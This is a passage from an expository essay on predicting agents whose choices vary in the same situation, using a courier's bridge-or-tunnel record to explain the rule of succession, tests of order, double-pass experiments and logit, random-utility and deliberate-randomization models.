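# Predicting an agent that has chosen differently in the same situation

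## The forecasting problem and the terms it needs

People, animals and computer programs often respond in different ways to what looks like the same situation. A shopper who bought tea last week buys coffee this week, though the shelf and the prices are the same. A chess program plays two different replies to the same opening position. Such agents are harder to forecast from past behaviour than a perfectly regular agent, because their past contains precedents for more than one next step. Decision theorists, experimental psychologists and computer scientists have all worked on the problem (economists mostly call it stochastic choice), and they disagree about where the variation comes from. The disagreement matters to a forecaster because the same record can justify different forecasts, depending on what caused it.

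Suppose a courier has driven to the same junction on ten mornings. Each morning she heard the same traffic report and could cross the river by bridge or tunnel. She took the bridge six times and the tunnel four times. On the eleventh morning she reaches the junction and hears the same report. What should someone who knows only this about her expect her to do?

A probability for each route shows how nearly even her record is. Answering only "the bridge", the route she has taken more often, leaves that out, and the answer will be wrong on about four mornings in ten if she goes on as before.

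The courier is the *agent*, the person, animal or program whose choice somebody is trying to forecast. The *predictor* is the person or program making the forecast. A *condition* is the situation as the predictor describes it, here "at the junction, with this traffic report, both routes open". Two mornings count as the same condition if that description fits both, so whether they do depends on how much detail the predictor includes. A *branch* is one course of behaviour that the agent has shown in a condition, with all that follows from it. The bridge branch includes the turn onto the ramp and whatever the courier does once she reaches the far bank.

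*Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the agent does in each condition. It can assign a single action to a condition ("always the bridge") or a probability to each option ("the bridge with probability 0.6, otherwise the tunnel"). The *choice probability* is the chance that the agent takes a given option in a given condition. The observed frequency is only evidence about this probability. A fair coin gives exactly six heads in ten tosses about one time in five, so a courier who is equally likely to take either route could easily have produced this record of six bridge trips in ten.

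### Why a fixed preference cannot fit the record

The textbook theory of choice starts from preferences. If the courier strictly prefers one route in this condition, she takes it every time. Her record of six bridge mornings and four tunnel mornings therefore has probability zero whichever route she strictly prefers. A predictor who had divided all belief between these two hypotheses would have seen both refuted the first time she changed route, and would have had no basis for further forecasts.

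In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), the philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak listed ways to deal with this problem. A theorist can keep the theory as a standard of rational choice and attribute the deviations to error. A theorist can also deny that the options were the same on both occasions, much as a dollar now differs from a dollar in ten minutes. A third option is to treat every reversal as a sign of indifference, though Davidson and Marschak expected that in practice this would make people indifferent about nearly everything. A worse defect for forecasting is that an indifferent courier may do either thing, and the theory assigns no probability to either.

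Their remaining suggestions use choice probabilities, either to define preference or as part of the theory's axioms. Under the definitions they adopted, an agent *absolutely* prefers the bridge if she takes it with probability 1, *stochastically* prefers it if the probability is between one half and 1, and is indifferent only if it is exactly one half. The courier's record of six bridges and four tunnels is now possible under any choice probability strictly between 0 and 1, though much more likely under some than others.

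The alternative is that a hidden variable determines the route. This variable changes from morning to morning and is missing from the predictor's description. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober model variable choice this way in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). In their model, the agent is in one of several mental states, each with its own fixed ranking of the options, and the probability of choosing x over y is the total probability of the states in which x ranks above y. Each choice then follows a strict preference, and choices vary only because the agent moves between states.

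A predictor who cannot observe the state must still use a probability, so the forecast for the eleventh morning may be the same under both accounts. The accounts differ in whether more information could improve that forecast. If a hidden variable exists, somebody may find it, and a forecast of 0.6 can then move close to 0 or 1. If the courier's choice is a matter of chance in some deeper sense, no further detail about the morning will help.

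A special case of the probabilistic account treats the variation as error around a fixed preference. It is a weak explanation of this record because it implies that the courier prefers the bridge but takes the tunnel by mistake on four mornings out of ten. Regenwetter and colleagues accept this kind of explanation for people who are nearly always consistent, but find it unsatisfying when the error rate has to approach one half, which seems right.

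### Cyclic preferences and abandoned plans

Two other patterns go by the name of inconsistency, and neither is the courier's.

Suppose a ferry also crosses the river. A courier who takes the bridge over the tunnel, the tunnel over the ferry and the ferry over the bridge has *cyclic* preferences. No assignment of utilities can represent them, because the bridge would need a higher utility than the tunnel, the tunnel a higher utility than the ferry, and the ferry a higher utility than the bridge. Yet she may make the same choice every time she faces a given pair, in which case a predictor who had seen her choose once from each pair could forecast her choices between them perfectly.

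In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles in the laboratory. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differed so little in their chances of winning that he expected people to compare them by prize, and to consider the chances only when the gambles were far apart. One subject picked the gamble with the bigger prize on 75 to 85 percent of trials in each of the four neighbouring pairs, but on only 15 percent of trials when choosing between the first and last gambles. His majority choices form a cycle, and he also varied from trial to trial within each pair, so his data contain both kinds of inconsistency.

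That overlap makes cycles hard to establish. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always chooses the nearer meeting place. Her student repeatedly offers her two of three places, and she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each on 20 of 30 occasions. These totals form a cycle, although her ranking on any single day does not.

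A mixture of orderly rankings cannot produce every pattern of choices, so the idea can be tested. For any three options, P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) cannot exceed 1. The adviser's figures give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. A second adviser in the example chooses A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time each, and A over C 70 percent of the time. These figures give 1.1, so no mixture of orderly rankings can produce them, even though the adviser's majority choices form a consistent order. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the limit to many sets of human and animal choices, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. *Risky decision making*, a later paper on the same question, also argues that the claimed cases of cyclic preference did not properly allow for mixtures of true preferences. The evidence for cycles is therefore disputed, though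 nobody in the dispute doubts that people's choices vary.

An abandoned plan is a mismatch between an intention and an act. For example, the courier decides in the evening to take the tunnel, but takes the bridge in the morning. If she does this ten days in a row, her plans are no guide to her route, but her choice is easy to forecast because she has taken the bridge every time. She could also follow her plan every day and still have a record split six to four between the two routes.

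### How common mixed records are

Well before economists took an interest, psychologists knew that a person can respond differently when the same situation is repeated. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Moscati's history of early attempts to measure utility, traces the idea to Louis Leon Thurstone. In 1927 Thurstone wrote that a person who compares the same two stimuli more than once, such as two lights for brightness, will sometimes rank one higher and sometimes the other. The theory of risky choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 did not allow for this variation, because it assumed that a person who prefers one gamble to another will keep preferring it.

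Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, had subjects choose repeatedly whether to accept gambles. As Moscati describes the experiment, ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen played a version of poker with dice, in which they could lose 5 cents or win a stated sum. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, report that fourteen subjects finished, over about four months. Mosteller and Nogee expected a subject to accept the same gamble on some occasions and refuse it on others. They counted him as indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time, and worked out his utilities from those points. This method assumes that, over many choices in identical conditions, a person takes the option with the larger expected utility more than half the time. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response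 Sequential Method* (1964) calls this assumption the Fechner postulate.

The method worked for all but one subject, an undergraduate whose choices were too erratic to yield a utility curve. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to forecast choices among more complicated gambles. They reported that the forecasts were not as good as they might have hoped, but were right in general direction.

In Tversky's experiment, eight subjects faced each of ten pairs of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in. Only two of the 80 records, one for each subject and pair, are unanimous. This is an extreme case, because Tversky had picked the eight from 18 volunteers whose earlier choices he had checked for signs of cycles, and he had made the gambles hard to tell apart in value. But Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in their survey *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, also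 report that almost all subjects choose differently from the same set of options at least once, and that most do so often.

*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people reversed 20 to 30 percent of their choices when asked a second time, and close to half for some tasks. The courier is near the top of these rates. With a constant 0.6 chance of taking the bridge, she would take different routes on 48 percent of all pairs of mornings. An agent with a reversal rate of 20 to 30 percent has a stronger preference, and takes the favoured option between 82 and 89 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that the agent favours one option equally strongly in every question, which is surely false.

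In an early pilot study, by contrast, Davidson and Marschak found that their subjects almost always repeated their earlier choice, even between gambles of equal average value. The subjects' remarks suggested that they were simply remembering their earlier answers, so Davidson and Marschak never offered the same pair twice in the main experiment. A perfectly uniform record can therefore come from memory rather than from a strong preference. For the same reason, laboratory rates may not apply to the courier, who presumably remembers which way she went yesterday. But some people vary their answers, apparently on purpose, even when an experimenter tells them that the question is a repeat, so memory does not always produce uniformity.

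### The counting forecast

The simplest forecast for the eleventh morning uses nothing but the two totals. Suppose that the courier takes the bridge with some constant probability p, independently each morning, and that before seeing any choices the predictor considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. This starting assumption is a *uniform prior*. The chance of any particular sequence of six bridges and four tunnels is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, so after ten mornings the predictor weights each value of p by that quantity. The weighted average of p is the forecast:

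(6 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

The general formula, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the count of each route, as if the predictor had already seen the courier take the bridge once and the tunnel once. With ten mornings, this moves the estimate slightly from the raw frequency of 0.60 towards one half. With a thousand mornings, the adjustment would be negligible. It matters most at the start. After a single bridge morning, the formula gives the bridge a probability of 2/3, while the raw frequency would give it a probability of 1.

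The same calculation leaves p very uncertain after ten mornings. The middle 95 percent of the weight on p runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, and there is still a 27 percent chance that the courier leans towards the tunnel. A predictor can reasonably announce 0.58 for tomorrow while knowing little about the courier's underlying habit.

The count ignores the order of the courier's choices and what caused them. Six bridge mornings and four tunnel mornings can occur in 210 different orders, and the formula gives 0.58 for all of them. If the six bridge mornings all came first, most people would suspect that the courier had changed her habit and would think the tunnel much more likely than the bridge. The formula also gives the same forecast for a courier who tosses a weighted coin as for one who takes the bridge whenever her load is too tall for the tunnel, although a glance at the van would show which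 route the second courier will take.

The formula also leaves out payoffs. If the bridge toll doubles overnight, the predictor has reason to expect the tunnel, but the totals don't show how much the courier minds paying. The calculation also assumes that she acts as if nobody were forecasting her choice. If someone tells her at the junction that she will probably take the bridge, she might take the tunnel to be contrary, or settle on the bridge because it now seems normal. Her choices on ten mornings when nobody gave her a forecast are poor evidence of how she would react to one.

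## Checking whether the situations were the same

The counting forecast treats the courier's ten mornings as repetitions of one situation, but they are the same only as the predictor describes them. Something missing from that description may have differed from morning to morning and determined which route she took.

### What the description can miss

Only the courier knows some of the details, such as how tall her load is and when her first customer expects her. Her memory and mood vary too, so a long wait on the bridge yesterday may put her off it today. She may dislike taking the same route twice in a row, in which case her last choice is part of the situation. Over several weeks she may learn which route is quicker, or her habits may change for no reason she could name.

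*State aliasing* occurs when two situations fit the same description but differ in a way that matters to the agent. A courier may always follow the rule of taking the bridge only with tall loads, but a predictor who doesn't record the loads sees a six-to-four split in her choices. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of someone who skips their usual restaurant because a former partner is walking in. A researcher who leaves the former partner out of the model will mistake this change for randomness.

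In *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, Duraj (2018) bases a theory of variable choice on the gap between what an agent knows and what an outside analyst can observe. In one example, an analyst studying an employer at a job fair records a single characteristic of each applicant, such as education level, but not the exact task on offer or the applicant's other qualities. The employer may therefore hire one applicant and turn away another who looks identical in the analyst's data. The agent's beliefs and tastes also change over time, but past choices help the analyst because current beliefs and tastes are correlated with earlier ones. To recover these beliefs and tastes fully, the analyst would need to know the long-run frequency of each choice after each possible history, for many different sets of options, which is far more data than the courier's record contains.

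The predictor needs to find the few details that change the courier's choice, and the easiest place to start is the order of the choices already on record. Adding detail until no two mornings match would remove the aliasing, but it would also leave the predictor with no precedents.

### Tests that use only the order

In this literature, *noise* means the variation in an agent's choices that a model does not explain. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) points out that psychologists often assume this variation is independent from one response to the next. The counting forecast relies on the same assumption, and a predictor can check it by counting *runs*, which are unbroken stretches of the same choice.

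If the courier took the bridge on the first six mornings and the tunnel on the last four, her record has only two runs, or unbroken stretches of the same choice. Of the 210 possible orders of six bridges and four tunnels, only two have so few runs, one with all the bridges first and one with all the tunnels first. If order is irrelevant, all 210 are equally likely, so the chance of two runs is 2/210, or about 1 percent. Since the average over all the orders is 5.8 runs, a predictor who sees two should doubt that the mornings were interchangeable.

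The next check is whether the courier's choice depends on her previous one. Three mornings followed a tunnel morning, and she took the tunnel on all three. Applying the rule of succession to those three mornings alone gives the tunnel a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.8. The forecast for the bridge on the eleventh morning falls from 0.58 to 0.20, although the totals are the same as before.

With only ten mornings, these checks can detect only extreme patterns. Suppose the order was three bridges, two tunnels, three bridges and two tunnels. The courier took the bridge on four of the six mornings that followed a bridge, but on only one of the three that followed a tunnel. Chance could easily have produced this apparent tendency to repeat herself, since 19 percent of the 210 possible orders have four runs or fewer. The same proportions over a hundred mornings would be hard to dismiss as chance.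 The 1 percent figure for two runs also applies only if the predictor decided to count runs before looking at the record, because someone who looks for any striking pattern will find one more often than that.

Comparing early mornings with late ones can reveal slow drift. The courier took the bridge on the first six mornings and the tunnel on the next four, which means the bridge on all of the first five mornings and on one of the last five. If every order of these ten choices were equally likely, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 5 percent of the time.

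Drift can also look like dependence on the last choice. Suppose a courier takes the bridge rather than the tunnel with probability 0.9 on each of the first 50 mornings and 0.3 on each of the next 50, regardless of what she did the day before. She will take the bridge about 75 percent of the time after a bridge morning, but only about 38 percent of the time after a tunnel morning. This happens because most bridge mornings fall in the early period, when she was also likely to take the bridge the next morning. To separate the two effects, a predictor has to test for dependence within each period.

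The ten-morning record is too short for that, but the two explanations give different forecasts once the courier takes the bridge again. If she tends to repeat herself, the relevant precedents are the six mornings that followed a bridge morning. She took the bridge on five of them, which gives a forecast of 0.75. If her habit changed after the sixth morning, the relevant record is four tunnels and one bridge, which gives 2/7, or about 0.29. (Models of switching between branches, which a later section covers, can weigh both possibilities at once.)

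### Practice without feedback

Early and late choices can differ even when the agent has learned nothing new about the options. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, a 2025 discussion paper from the University of Bonn, Dohmen and Gerasimou gave 308 subjects in Britain and Germany 15 sets of two to four lotteries. Each set appeared five times, and subjects did not find out what any lottery paid until the end. They could put off a decision, at the risk of a small fee.

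Dohmen and Gerasimou checked whether each subject's 15 choices in a round fitted one strict ranking of the lotteries. In the first round 34 percent of subjects passed, and by the fifth 57.5 percent did. The average decision time fell from 20.7 seconds to 8.1.

A rise in the number of subjects whose choices are consistent with one another means that some people changed their answers in ways that removed contradictions. Memory is an obvious alternative explanation, as it was for Davidson and Marschak's pilot subjects, but a subject who only repeats old answers will also repeat the contradictions among them.

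At the end, Dohmen and Gerasimou asked subjects which lottery they now preferred in the pairs where their first-round and fifth-round choices had differed, without saying which choice had come first. Subjects preferred their later choice 71 percent of the time and their earlier choice 25.5 percent of the time. Dohmen and Gerasimou think this suggests that the subjects had been learning their own preferences. This is weaker evidence than the consistency result, because a subject may simply have remembered the more recent answer.

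This gives a forecaster reason to weight recent choices more heavily when the agent is new to the task, but less reason when the agent has made the same decision for years. Even after practice, more than two-fifths of subjects still failed the consistency test in the fifth round. How often subjects postponed decisions also hardly changed, with 98 postponements in the first round and 97 in the last.

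### Adding a variable to the description

The order tests can show that something changed, but not what. To identify the change, the predictor adds a candidate variable to the description of the situation and checks whether the forecasts improve. If the load determines the route, for example, then the predictor had been treating two situations as one, and the agent took the same route every time within each.

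A predictor who checks enough variables is likely to find one that seems to fit by chance. Suppose the predictor tries 50 yes-or-no facts about the ten mornings, such as whether it was raining or whether the courier wore a hat, and none of them is related to the route. If each fact is as likely to be true as false on any morning, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one will line up with the route, directly or in reverse, on nine or more of the ten mornings.

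The standard protection is *held-out data*. The predictor chooses and fits the variable on one part of the record, forecasts the rest, and keeps the variable only if it improves those forecasts. When drift is possible, the held-out part should be the most recent, because real forecasts use the past to predict the future. Ten mornings are too few to split, so the courier's predictor would do better to write down the suspected variable now and test it on the next ten.

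A predictor can also have the right variables and combine them wrongly. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a review of computational models, warns that a high noise estimate may only mean the researcher fitted the wrong model, for example because patients were following a simple rule of thumb. The remedy is to compare several models on the same held-out choices.

### Showing the agent the same thing twice

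Testing variables one by one does not show how much regularity remains undiscovered. Perception researchers estimate that amount with the *double-pass method*, which does not require them to know what the regularity is. They show a person a set of stimuli, such as faint patterns hidden in visual static, and later show the same set again, including the same static. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applies the method to word recognition and calls the two showings the first pass and the second pass. Researchers using the method then calculate how often the person was right and how often the person gave the same answer to a stimulus both times.

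*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* describes the usual model, in which each answer depends on the sum of two quantities. One comes entirely from the stimulus and so is the same on both passes, while the other, called internal noise, takes a new random value each time. The rate of agreement and the rate of correct answers are together enough to estimate the size of the noise relative to the part that comes from the stimulus. If the person has an odd but reliable reaction to a particular speckle in the static, that reaction will recur when the speckle does and raise the rate of agreement.

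The same reasoning applies to the courier. Someone who takes the bridge with a fixed probability p, independently each time, will choose differently on two occasions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 48 percent for p = 0.6. Suppose the predictor could replay each morning exactly, with the same load and the same customers waiting. If the courier then changed her route on only 10 percent of the replays, most of the variation in her record would come from differences between the mornings. If she changed it on 48 percent, nothing in the replayed details would explain her choices.

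When a trial is repeated in a perception experiment, people typically give the same answer about three times in four, and researchers use this figure to judge how good a model could be. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* tested models of how people see boundaries between textures, using 1,000 images that five observers had each judged twice. Two of the models agreed with the observers almost as often as the observers agreed with themselves, with a median difference of about one to two percentage points.

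The study treats self-agreement as an upper limit on a model's performance, but this limit is slightly too low. According to *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, if a person repeats a share x of their answers to a two-way question, the best possible model would match between x and (1 + √(2x − 1))/2 of their answers. For x = 0.75, that is between 75 and 85 percent. The lower figure applies when some answers are certain and the rest are coin tosses, and the upper one when every answer is equally uncertain. A model that only equals the person's self-agreement may therefore still fall short of the best possible model.

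In this method, noise means everything that changed between the two passes, and researchers may be able to measure the cause of some of it. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* sorts repeated trials by the phase of a brain rhythm just before the stimulus appears, and links that phase to the amount of internal noise. The person must also not notice the repeats, because remembering them would raise the rate of agreement.

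### Repeated games in the Horizon Task

Wang and Wilson applied this idea to decisions about money, using an adapted version of the Horizon Task. *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) introduced the task to study when people try an option they know little about. In each game, a participant plays two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenter dictates the first four plays so that everyone has the same information, and the participant then makes either one free choice or six. With six choices, trying the less familiar machine can be worthwhile because the participant has time to use what they learn.

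People explore more in the six-choice games. They favour the machine they have seen less of (*directed exploration*), and their choices follow the payouts less closely (*random exploration*). Researchers mainly compare the first free choice, because at that point the two kinds of game differ only in how many choices remain.

Wang and Wilson tested whether random exploration is really random. Their participants played more than 150 games each, and every game came up twice, several minutes apart, with the same four opening plays and the same payouts. They dropped 15 of the 80 students because their choices were too close to guessing, and analysed the remaining 65. They calculated the expected rate of reversals as 2p(1 − p), separately for each difference in payouts and each balance of information. Using a single p for all games would have mixed easy choices with hard ones and made the expected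 rate too high.

The participants changed their choice less often than pure chance predicts, but far more often than they would have if the opening plays had determined their choices. Wang and Wilson estimate from a fitted model that about 14 percent of the unexplained variation was a fixed response to what the participant had seen, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 29 percent. In simulations, their method underestimated this fixed part by about a third. If the same bias affects the main result, the true share is closer to a quarter.

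Chance accounts for at most the remaining 86 percent of the variation, because that figure also includes the effects of anything that differed between the two showings of a game, such as where the participant was looking, whether they were fidgeting, and what they remembered from earlier games. Both parts of the variation were larger in the six-choice games, by a similar factor. Wang and Wilson suggest that the payouts influence people's choices less when more choices remain.

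### A search for structure with neural networks

Repeating a game cannot reveal a pattern that depends on earlier games or on a gradual change of strategy. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combined earlier Horizon Task experiments to look for such patterns. The combined data covered 1,392 participants and 169,376 games, split almost equally between the one-choice and six-choice conditions.

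Luo and colleagues started with the standard logistic model, which turns the difference in value between the two machines into a choice probability. It has three adjustable numbers: a bonus for the less familiar machine, a leaning towards the left or right, and the amount of noise. This model explains six-choice games less well than one-choice games. If that is because people follow patterns too complicated for three numbers to capture, neural networks, which can represent very complicated patterns, should close the gap. They trained several kinds of network and tested them on games kept out of the training. The table gives the percentage of first free choices that each method predicted correctly, with the results for the different kinds of network averaged.

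| Data given to the model | Logistic, one choice | Logistic, six choices | Networks, one choice | Networks, six choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current game, all participants pooled | 80.7 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| Current game and who was playing | 79.9 | 73.7 | 81.9 | 75.9 |
| Each participant's first game only | 88.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 75.3 |
| Current game and earlier games | not fitted | not fitted | 78.4 | 73.0 |

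The gap appears in every row. Giving the networks the player's identity improved their predictions by about two percentage points in each condition, so the gap stayed at about six points. The typical probability assigned to a participant's actual choice also rose, from 0.58 for the logistic model to 0.65 for the best of these networks. People's choices therefore contained regularities that the logistic model had treated as noise, but finding them did not make the six-choice games as predictable as the others.

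Luo and colleagues also suggest that the networks had found some structure in the six-choice games, because the gap between the one-choice and six-choice conditions was narrower for the networks in the first-game comparison. The table doesn't support this. The networks predicted both conditions less accurately than the logistic model did, and the gap was narrower only because their accuracy fell further below the logistic model's in the one-choice games. The test set for this comparison was also small, at about 139 games.

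The test of earlier games is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues let their networks carry information from one game to the next, and the networks learned to give it little weight. But this information covered only the four dictated plays of each earlier game, not the participant's own free choices. Nobody checked whether people tended to repeat or avoid their own last choice, which is one of the first things a predictor would check in the courier's record. These networks were also less accurate than networks given only the current game and the participant's identity, so they may have used the history poorly.

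A further analysis covered all six free choices in the longer games. Choices became more predictable as fewer remained, which fits the idea that people vary their behaviour while exploring is still useful. Even the last choice was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game, although exploring was no longer useful by then. But the network based its predictions only on the four dictated plays and its own earlier predictions, while the participant had seen five more payouts by the last choice. Some of the remaining unpredictability may therefore come from state aliasing in the analysis.

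The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its discussion. Luo and colleagues accept that the remaining gap does not prove the choices irreducibly random, because they had no measurements of gaze, small movements, attention, arousal or boredom. Their failure to close the gap is evidence against explanations based on the current game's payouts, since many kinds of network had a large amount of data on those and could have found a strong pattern. It provides very little evidence about causes that nobody recorded.

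No search of this kind could settle the question. A computer program can choose its route with a pseudo-random number generator, a formula that produces random-looking numbers from a starting value. Its choices would pass the run test and the neural networks would fail to predict them, but anyone who knew the formula and the starting value could predict every one.

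## Three explanations of inconsistent choice and the forecast each gives

As long as the courier's mornings stay the same, a predictor can forecast her route from the totals without knowing why it varies. But if roadworks slow traffic on the bridge, none of the ten recorded mornings is an exact precedent. The predictor then has to judge how much the delay will affect her choice, which depends on what produced the six-to-four split.

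Researchers have offered three main explanations. The courier may have a stable preference and sometimes act against it by mistake. Her preference may itself change from one morning to the next. Or she may be varying her route on purpose.

### A stable preference with errors

The simplest model of error is the *constant tremble*. The courier always prefers the same route, but on any morning she takes the other one by mistake with a fixed probability r, which is less than one half. If she prefers the bridge, then

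P(bridge) = 1 − r

and an error rate of 0.4 fits her record. In this model the error rate has nothing to do with how much is at stake. She would take the wrong route as often when it cost her an hour as when it cost her a minute, which is hard to believe of a working driver.

Most models therefore let the error rate depend on *strength of preference*, which is how much more the agent values one option than another. The idea comes from research on perception. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) cites more than a century of experiments in which people judged which of two lines was longer, or which of two lights was brighter, and made more mistakes when the two were closer in length or brightness.

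The usual formula is the *logit rule*, also called the softmax, Luce or Boltzmann rule. If B is the value of the bridge to the courier and T is the value of the tunnel, then

P(bridge) = exp(B/s) / (exp(B/s) + exp(T/s))

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x, and s is the *noise parameter*. The odds of the bridge against the tunnel are exp((B − T)/s), so they grow exponentially with the difference in value. When s is close to zero, the courier nearly always takes the route she values more. When s is very large, she might as well toss a fair coin.

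Choices in a single condition reveal only the ratio (B − T)/s, because a slight preference with little noise produces the same record as a strong preference with a lot of noise. It is convenient to set s to 1 and measure value in units of noise. Odds of 0.6 to 0.4 then imply a difference in value of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. (Inferring values from whole sequences of actions is a harder problem, which a later section covers.)

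The *drift diffusion model* is one account of how such errors arise. In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, describe, the agent receives a stream of noisy signals about which option is better and keeps a running total X:

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(B − T) + noise

The constant α sets how strongly the difference in value pushes the total. The courier takes the bridge if the total reaches an upper threshold, and the tunnel if it reaches a lower one. When the two routes are close in value, the total wanders for longer before reaching a threshold, so she decides more slowly and errs more often. If the steps are very small and the thresholds are equally far from zero, the choice probabilities follow the logit rule exactly. Moving the thresholds further from zero lowers the noise parameter.

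### Preferences that change from morning to morning

In a *random utility* model, the agent makes no mistakes. Each morning the courier has a particular set of values, drawn from some probability distribution, and she takes the route that is best according to those values:

P(bridge) = the probability that B is greater than T that morning

The mental states in Regenwetter and colleagues' model work this way. Agranov and Ortoleva list the usual reasons for such changes, including mood, new information and how the options are presented.

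The logit rule is also a random utility model. Suppose the courier's preference for the bridge each morning is 0.405 plus a random amount, which may be negative, and she takes the bridge whenever the sum is above zero. If the random amounts follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, her choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule. The formula is the same whether the random amount is an error of judgement or a real change of taste, so a predictor can't tell which it is from how well the logit rule fits.

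The forecast depends on how a courier's preferences vary from morning to morning. If she is nearly undecided every morning, a short delay may change her choice. If she strongly prefers the bridge on six mornings and the tunnel on four, a short delay would not change her choice on any of them.

### Varying on purpose

*Deliberate randomization* means varying one's choices on purpose because one prefers a mixture to either option alone. The economist Mark Machina proposed this explanation in 1985, and *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018; published 2019) turned it into a formal theory. In this theory, the agent considers every possible mixture of the available options and chooses the best one according to a fixed preference. The agent mixes only because doing so leads to a better overall distribution of outcomes.

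One kind of preference that fits the theory uses two scores, averages each over the mixture, and multiplies the averages. Suppose the courier cares about speed and calm. She gives the bridge 6 for speed and 2 for calm, and the tunnel 1 for speed and 7 for calm. If she takes the bridge with probability q, the value of her policy is

V(q) = (1 + 5q)(7 − 5q)

Always taking the bridge is worth 12, and always taking the tunnel is worth 7. The best policy is q = 0.6, which averages 4 on each score and is worth 16. This courier's preference never changes and she makes no errors, yet she takes each route some of the time.

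Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast their theory with a model by Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, in which the agent maximizes ordinary expected value minus a penalty that depends only on the choice probabilities. If that penalty is q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at an even split, the best q satisfies ln(q/(1 − q)) = B − T. This is the logit rule again, but here the agent chooses q deliberately.

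### Indifference and incomplete preference

The courier may also be exactly indifferent between the routes. In that case, even a slight delay on the bridge would make her take the tunnel every time. Agranov and Ortoleva doubt that indifference explains much variation in choice, because it requires the two options to be exactly equal in value. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues exclude it by definition, since they count an agent as truly randomizing only if its choices still vary after either option becomes slightly worse.

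With an *incomplete preference*, the courier cannot rank the routes. The bridge is faster and the tunnel is calmer, and she has no settled view of how much speed she would give up for calm. Making the bridge a minute slower doesn't help her decide, so she may go on varying her choice. This explanation allows either choice but gives the predictor no probability for each. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that incompleteness cannot explain why people choose more consistently as options differ more in value, unless one also assumes that preferences are most incomplete near indifference.

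### When the bridge gets slower

Suppose the roadworks lower the value of the bridge by 0.5, on the scale where the noise parameter is 1. Under the logit rule, the difference in value falls from 0.405 to −0.095, and the probability that the agent chooses the bridge becomes 1/(1 + exp(0.095)) = 0.48. The other explanations fit the old record equally well but give different forecasts.

| Explanation | Assumption about the courier | Bridge before | Bridge after |
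|---|---|---|---|
| Logit rule | She values the bridge 0.405 more than the tunnel | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Strong daily preferences | Whenever she prefers the bridge, it is by more than 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Constant tremble, weak preference | She prefers the bridge by less than 0.5 and errs 40 percent of the time | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Constant tremble, strong preference | She prefers the bridge by more than 0.5 and errs 40 percent of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 |
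| Indifference | The routes are exactly equal in value | 0.60 | 0 |

These forecasts assume that her true choice probability was exactly 0.6, although an estimate from ten mornings is very uncertain. They also assume that the delay does not change her noise parameter or error rate, and that drivers avoiding the bridge do not clog the tunnel.

In all random utility models, the delay lowers the probability that the courier takes the bridge by the share of mornings on which she would have preferred the bridge, but by less than the delay lowers its utility. That share is about 12 percent under the logit rule, and zero if her daily preferences are strong.

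With a constant tremble, the delay matters only if it reverses her preference. If it does, she now prefers the tunnel and takes the slower bridge by mistake 40 percent of the time. This forecast of 0.40 is safer than the earlier one of 0.60 because it also holds if she preferred the tunnel all along. She may have, since her record is only 2.25 times as likely if she prefers the bridge as if she prefers the tunnel, given the same error rate.

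The courier who balances speed against calm is not in the table because her scores are on a different scale. If the delay lowers the bridge's speed score from 6 to 5, her best mixture is to take the bridge with probability of about 0.58. If the score falls to 3, the probability falls to 0.45. If she instead randomizes in the way that reproduces the logit rule, the forecast is 0.48, as before. To forecast her response, the predictor therefore needs to know both that she varies on purpose and what she gains from it.

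A predictor who cannot decide between the explanations can average their forecasts, weighting each by the probability of its explanation. With equal weights on forecasts of 0.48, 0.60 and 0.40, the average is 0.49. Experiments can help set the weights.

### The same question three times in a row

If people choose differently because their mood or information changes, they should stop doing so when the same question is repeated within seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by having 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between pairs of lotteries that paid between $0.25 and $10. One randomly drawn round determined their payment, so they could not spread their risk across several prizes.

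In the first part, each of ten questions came up several times, far apart and without warning. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. Ninety percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question in the first part, and 71 percent did so in the later part.

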